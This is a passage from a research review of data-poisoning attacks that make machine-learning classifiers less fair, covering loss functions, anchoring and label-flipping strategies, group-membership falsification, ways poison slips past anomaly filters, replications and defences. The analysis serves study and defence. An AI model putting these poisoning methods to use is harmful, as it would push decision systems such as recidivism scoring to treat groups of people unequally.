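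The claim about accuracy is true in part. Solans and colleagues give no accuracy figures in the text, but the scales of their plots give a rough idea. In the plot for the different kinds of model, the accuracy scale is marked from 0.60 to 0.66 and the demographic parity scale from −0.3 to −0.8, so accuracy probably varied by several percentage points and parity by tens of points. In the plot that compares the attacks, the accuracy scale goes down to 0.45, which is worse than tossing a coin, so at least one attack must have reduced accuracy severely, possibly the black-box attack with a lot of poison.

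Whether the attack is hard to detect depends on what the developer checks. A developer who looks only at accuracy could miss it, particularly at low poisoning fractions. Comparing the groups' rates of favourable predictions on clean data would directly measure what the attacker set out to change. The paper's fairness plots make this kind of comparison, and the attack is clearly visible in them.

For such an audit, the developer needs test data that the attacker has not touched, which may be difficult to get if all the data come from the same public survey. The developer must also know which group each person belongs to. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, report that people who work on fairness in industry often lack the demographic data they feel they need to detect bias. A company that does not record race cannot compare its error rates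 by race, so an attack on a racial group could go unnoticed there for a long time.

The audit also needs enough people. If the test set is a fifth of the COMPAS data, split evenly between the groups, a fair model that accepts half of each group could show a gap of up to about 0.06 by chance. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) proposes a framework for separating real violations from chance in models trained on the COMPAS data. Such a test might miss a subtle attack, but it would detect the large changes that Solans and colleagues plot.

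An auditor can find a disparity without discovering that an attacker contributed to it. Ruiz Guinazu's logistic regression model had a demographic parity gap of 0.24 between Black and white defendants on COMPAS before any poisoning. An auditor who saw a gap of 0.35 might attribute all of it to the history of policing in Florida and never look for the invented records. The auditor would still know that the model was unfair and could refuse to use it, which would defeat the attack.

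Those records could also reveal the attack, since the search can produce combinations of features that no real person has. Solans and colleagues do not test whether a filter for unusual examples would catch them. Their claim about detection concerns the model's accuracy, so someone who inspected the training data might still notice something odd.

### What the paper leaves unspecified or untested

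Solans and colleagues list both race and gender as sensitive attributes in the COMPAS data but do not say which one defines the privileged and unprivileged groups, and the plots do not show it either. Other researchers have often used race, as in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, but the choice affects the sizes of the groups and the gap between them before the attack. Solans and colleagues also do not make clear whether the classifier used the sensitive attribute as a feature. If it did, the attack could directly change the weight the model gives to race or gender; otherwise, it had to work through related features such as criminal history. They released their code to help others reproduce the results, but readers should not need it to find out which people the attack harmed.

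Solans and colleagues use only one real data set and no neural networks, and suggest extending the work to both other data sets and neural networks. They also test no defence. The most obvious gap is that they don't attack fairness-constrained classifiers, which developers train under an explicit limit on the disparity between groups, although their method for generating artificial data comes from work on such classifiers. Such a limit might weaken the attack. It might also fail, because the developer would enforce it on training data that include the attacker's examples, and a model can satisfy the limit on those data while treating real people unequally.

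## How later work tested, rivalled and extended the attack

Later researchers built rival attacks, reran the original on new data and tried it on classifiers designed to be fair. Their results leave little doubt that poisoning can make a model less fair, but conflict on how well this attack does so.

### Two rival attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues presented two more poisoning attacks on fairness at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2021. They knew of only one other such attack, the one by Solans and colleagues, which they describe as concurrent work.

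Their influence attack keeps the gradient search but changes the loss that the attacker maximises:

L = ℓ_acc + λ × (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i)

The term ℓ_acc is the model's ordinary prediction loss, so the attacker also gains from errors. The sum measures the covariance between group membership and the model's scores. For each of N people, z_i is 1 if the person is privileged and 0 if not, and d(x_i) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The average of the z_i is z̄. The weight λ sets how much unfairness counts compared with errors.

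In the earlier example with six people, the Solans loss was highest when everyone had the same high score. The covariance avoids this weakness. It is 0 in that case, because raising everyone's score equally does not change it. It rises to about 0.44 when the unprivileged people score −0.5 and the privileged people score +1.5.

The attacker starts with two real examples, a privileged person with a favourable label and an unprivileged person with an unfavourable one, and copies them until there is enough poison. All the copies of an example move together. If an anomaly detector would reject an example after any step, the attacker moves it to the nearest acceptable position.

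The anchoring attack uses no gradients. The attacker places privileged examples with favourable labels near a privileged person with an unfavourable label, and unprivileged examples with unfavourable labels near an unprivileged person with a favourable label. Each target can be chosen at random, or it can be the person with the largest number of similar neighbours, so that the poison affects as many people as possible. Mehrabi and colleagues set the distance to zero in their experiments, which makes each poisoned example essentially a copy of a real person with the label reversed. This is close to the crude attack that Solans and colleagues did not try.

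Mehrabi and colleagues compared the attacks on COMPAS, a German credit data set and a survey of drug use, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The influence attack harmed fairness more than any other attack they tried, and anchoring beat the Solans loss in most cases. An accuracy-targeting attack had little effect on fairness, consistent with Solans and colleagues' comparison.

However, Mehrabi and colleagues did not run the original Solans algorithm. They put its loss into the optimiser from their own influence attack, which moves copies of only two examples, whereas Solans and colleagues optimise many different ones. They also print the loss without stating that the attacker invents its labels. If they used people's true labels, they tested a loss that mostly rewards errors. Their experiments therefore do not show how well the original attack would have performed. Still, the success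 of anchoring suggests that an attacker with enough poison may not need the gradients or surrogate that Solans and colleagues use.

Three teams later tried to reproduce the work of Mehrabi and colleagues, with mixed results. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) and Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) both published studies titled *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Tafuro and colleagues could not reproduce the results from the paper alone, and had difficulty even with the code. After they rewrote parts of the code and made many assumptions, their results supported three of the five main claims. They also found that changing the rule for when to stop the search affected how well the attacks worked.

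Nalmpantis and colleagues confirmed most of the claims. They report on their poster that both attacks outperformed other leading attacks, but they do not single out the Solans loss. They also reversed the influence attack to reduce bias, much as the earlier work on antidote data did for recommender systems. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) published *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’* in the journal ReScience C, which uses the mark "¬Re" for failed replications.

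### Poisoning models that have no gradients

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, object that attacks like the one by Solans and colleagues typically need a differentiable model, one whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters, which rules out decision trees. Solans and colleagues can partly answer this, since their black-box attacker needs gradients only for the surrogate model. But the objection still has some force, because their poison had a limited effect on tree models.

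Chan and Tong start from naive Bayes, which scores each possible label by multiplying frequencies from the training data: how common the label is, and how common the person's group and each of their other features are among people with that label. The model predicts the label with the higher score.

The attacker adds privileged people with favourable labels and unprivileged people with unfavourable ones, gives them random features, and keeps the two labels equally common overall. As the attacker adds more of these examples, the other features carry less information about the label and group membership carries more. Suppose the clean data contain 25 people in each combination of group and label. If the attacker adds 50 of each type of poisoned example, 75% of people with favourable labels are privileged, compared with 25% of those with unfavourable labels. Being privileged then multiplies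 the odds of a favourable prediction by 3. If the attacker adds 225 of each type instead, it multiplies them by 10.

Chan and Tong prove that, with enough poison, group membership alone decides every prediction, provided the classifier uses it as a feature. The theorem puts no limit on the amount of poison.

In Chan and Tong's practical attack, the attacker uses real people's features instead of random ones. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds privileged people it rejects and unprivileged people it accepts, and adds copies of them with the labels reversed. The attacker then retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. Chan and Tong generate 100 candidate poison sets this way and choose one that scores well on both unfairness and accuracy.

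They compare their method with anchoring, not with the attack by Solans and colleagues. The table shows how much accuracy and the parity gap between men and women changed on COMPAS when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones. The anchoring figures are for random targets and the candidate set that produced the most unfairness.

| Target model | Anchoring: parity gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Chan and Tong: parity gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy |
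|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | +0.259 | −0.065 | +0.776 | −0.419 |
| Logistic regression | +0.608 | −0.134 | +0.768 | −0.281 |
| Decision tree | −0.057 | −0.017 | +0.775 | −0.306 |
| K-nearest neighbours | +0.044 | −0.055 | +0.114 | −0.044 |

On the decision tree, anchoring slightly reduced the disparity, but Chan and Tong's attack raised it by 0.775, so developers cannot rely on a tree model for protection.

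These results do not support Chan and Tong's description of their attack as stealthy. The attacker had to add 5,771 invented people, and the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 0.281, which any developer would notice. Anchoring achieved about four fifths of the increase in disparity with less than half the loss of accuracy, so an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might well prefer it, even though it is cruder.

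### A re-test on five data sets

Ruiz Guinazu, at UCLouvain in Belgium, reran the original attack, which none of these experiments did, using the SecML library and parts of the code that Solans and colleagues had released. The data sets cover incomes, bank marketing, COMPAS, German credit and law students' bar exam results. Ruiz Guinazu generated the poisoned samples on a logistic regression surrogate and tested poisoning fractions of 1%, 5% and 15%.

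The targets were plain logistic regression and two fairness-constrained classifiers, which Solans and colleagues had not tested. Both constrained classifiers are forms of logistic regression that limit the covariance between group membership and the model's output. The classifier by Zafar and colleagues applies the limit to the scores. The maximum-entropy classifier by Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues applies it to the predicted probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

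Suppose, for example, that three privileged people score +1 and one scores −3, while three unprivileged people score −1 and one scores +3. Both groups have an average score of 0, so the covariance is 0 and the model satisfies Zafar and colleagues' limit. But 75% of the privileged group and 25% of the unprivileged group get a favourable prediction, so D is 0.33. The groups' average probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, and a tight limit on the difference between them would rule this model out.

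The attack had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy or fairness of plain logistic regression, but it raised the Zafar classifier's demographic parity gap, averaged over the five data sets, from about 0.074 without poison to 0.215 with 15% poison. The Zafar classifier's accuracy stayed flat or improved slightly.

The maximum-entropy classifier had an average gap of only 0.063 at 15% poison, but it lost accuracy. On the bar exam data, accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.73. Ruiz Guinazu sees this drop as an advantage because it would alert a developer.

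The example above may explain why the two fair classifiers differed. An attacker can place an invented person far from the decision boundary, where one extreme score offsets many ordinary ones in the average. The other classifier's limit uses predicted probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, so the same person distorts it much less.

Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the vulnerability comes from enforcing fairness, not from logistic regression itself. That makes fairness constraints sound more dangerous than they were in these tests. Poisoning removed the protection that the constraint was supposed to give, but on average it left the Zafar classifier only about as unfair as plain logistic regression trained on clean data, which had an average gap of about 0.23 on these data sets.

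### Why the re-test may differ from the original

The result for plain logistic regression conflicts with the 2020 experiments, in which similar amounts of poison made the same kind of model less fair on COMPAS. It is especially surprising because the surrogate was also logistic regression, which should have made this model the easiest to attack.

Ruiz Guinazu may have run a weaker version of the attack. They write that they optimised a single poisoned point in each run, but poisoning 15% of the COMPAS training set takes about 460 points. If the others were copies of that point, they all had the same label and pulled the model in one direction, whereas Solans and colleagues used different examples with both labels.

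The attack may also have targeted the wrong group. Ruiz Guinazu labels the unprivileged group 0 when explaining the attack, but labels the protected group 1 when describing the data. If the code mixed these up, the attacker was trying to help the group that the attacker in Solans and colleagues' paper tries to harm. Such an attack would first narrow the gap between the groups and then reverse it. This happened to the maximum-entropy classifier on the bank data, where the signed parity difference went from about −0.15 to +0.09. Across the five data sets, 1% and 5% poison made this classifier significantly fairer. Ruiz Guinazu suggests that the attack increases unfairness in whichever way is easiest in each data set, and that poison prepared on a plain surrogate transfers unreliably to this classifier. A mix-up would also explain the pattern, but nothing in the thesis confirms that there was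 one.

The statistical test could also have missed a real effect. It ranks the four conditions, from no poison to 15%, within each of 25 combinations of data set and data split, and compares the average ranks. The test could easily miss an attack that worked on COMPAS but not on the other four data sets. Ruiz Guinazu also reports results for the attack on plain logistic regression in one place, but states in another that this model was not under attack.

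The group each invented person belongs to also matters for the fairness-constrained classifiers. The Solans method does not specify this group, and Ruiz Guinazu does not explain how they assigned it. A different assignment might have changed the comparison between the two classifiers.

The re-test is therefore decent evidence that poisoned data can defeat a fairness constraint without lowering accuracy. It does little to show that plain logistic regression is safe, especially since Chan and Tong made that model much less fair with other kinds of poisoning.

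### Falsifying people's group membership

Ruiz Guinazu also tested an attack that Changhun Jo, Jy-yong Sohn and Kangwook Lee designed in 2022 specifically for fairness-constrained classifiers. In the version Ruiz Guinazu used, the attacker changes the recorded group of some people in the training data, but adds no new people and leaves features and labels unchanged.

Suppose an unfair model accepts 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The attacker records 20 of the accepted people in group A as members of group B. The records now show 40 acceptances among 80 people in A and 60 among 120 in B. Both rates are 50%, so the unfair model satisfies the constraint and the developer's training procedure can choose it.

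Jo and colleagues derive the smallest number of changes that achieves this:

|ad − bc| / max(a + c, b + d)

Here a and b are the numbers of people in group A whom the model rejects and accepts, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for group B. In the example, this gives |40 × 40 − 60 × 60| / 100, or 20.

On the maximum-entropy classifier, the attack raised the average parity gap from 0.063 to 0.187 when the fairness constraint was tightest. With the loosest constraint, the gap rose by only 0.044, because the clean model was already less fair. Neither fair classifier consistently resisted this attack better than the other, so the maximum-entropy classifier's advantage may be limited to attacks that add fictitious people.

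The attack did not affect plain logistic regression, and could not have, because in these experiments that model trains only on features and labels, and the attacker changed neither. Ruiz Guinazu nevertheless counts this as further evidence that fairness constraints create the vulnerability.

The attacker needs different access here, because survey respondents can misreport only their own group. A developer would find even that hard to check.

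### Defences and other kinds of model

An obvious defence is to remove unusual examples before training. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe two such filters. One removes examples that are too far from the average of their class. The other measures distance only along the line between the two classes' averages.

Mehrabi and colleagues designed their attacks to get past filters of this kind by moving every poisoned example into the region that the filter accepts. Anchoring hardly needs this adjustment, because its examples have the features of real people. A filter might catch a copy that looks nothing like other examples with its new label. But on COMPAS, where Ruiz Guinazu's logistic regression, trained on clean data, predicted only 68% of outcomes correctly, people with different labels are often similar, and many copies would pass.

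According to *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025), a training method that resists attacks on fairness can make the model less fair, but training without one leaves the model open to attack. The method could reduce fairness, for example, by giving less weight to unusual examples, since members of a small minority may look unusual simply because the data contain few of them.

Researchers have had more success defending clustering, which groups similar records without using labels. *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"* confirmed that an attack could make fair clustering methods less fair and that a defence called Consensus Fair Clustering resisted it. That defence does not carry over directly to the classifiers that Solans and colleagues attacked.

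Fairness attacks also target graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected in a network, such as the users of a social media site. In one such attack, the attacker adds invented nodes to the network. *Reassessing Fairness* replicated this attack and confirmed that it makes predictions less fair while keeping them useful, but only partly supported the claim that it works better than rival attacks. Tafuro and colleagues' partial replication is another reason to be cautious about rankings of attacks, which can depend on details such as when the search stops.

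Ruiz Guinazu calls the Solans attack pioneering, but advises researchers to test new fair classifiers against more recent attacks because this one gave such erratic results. The advice is sensible, although the re-test itself may have caused some of the erratic results.
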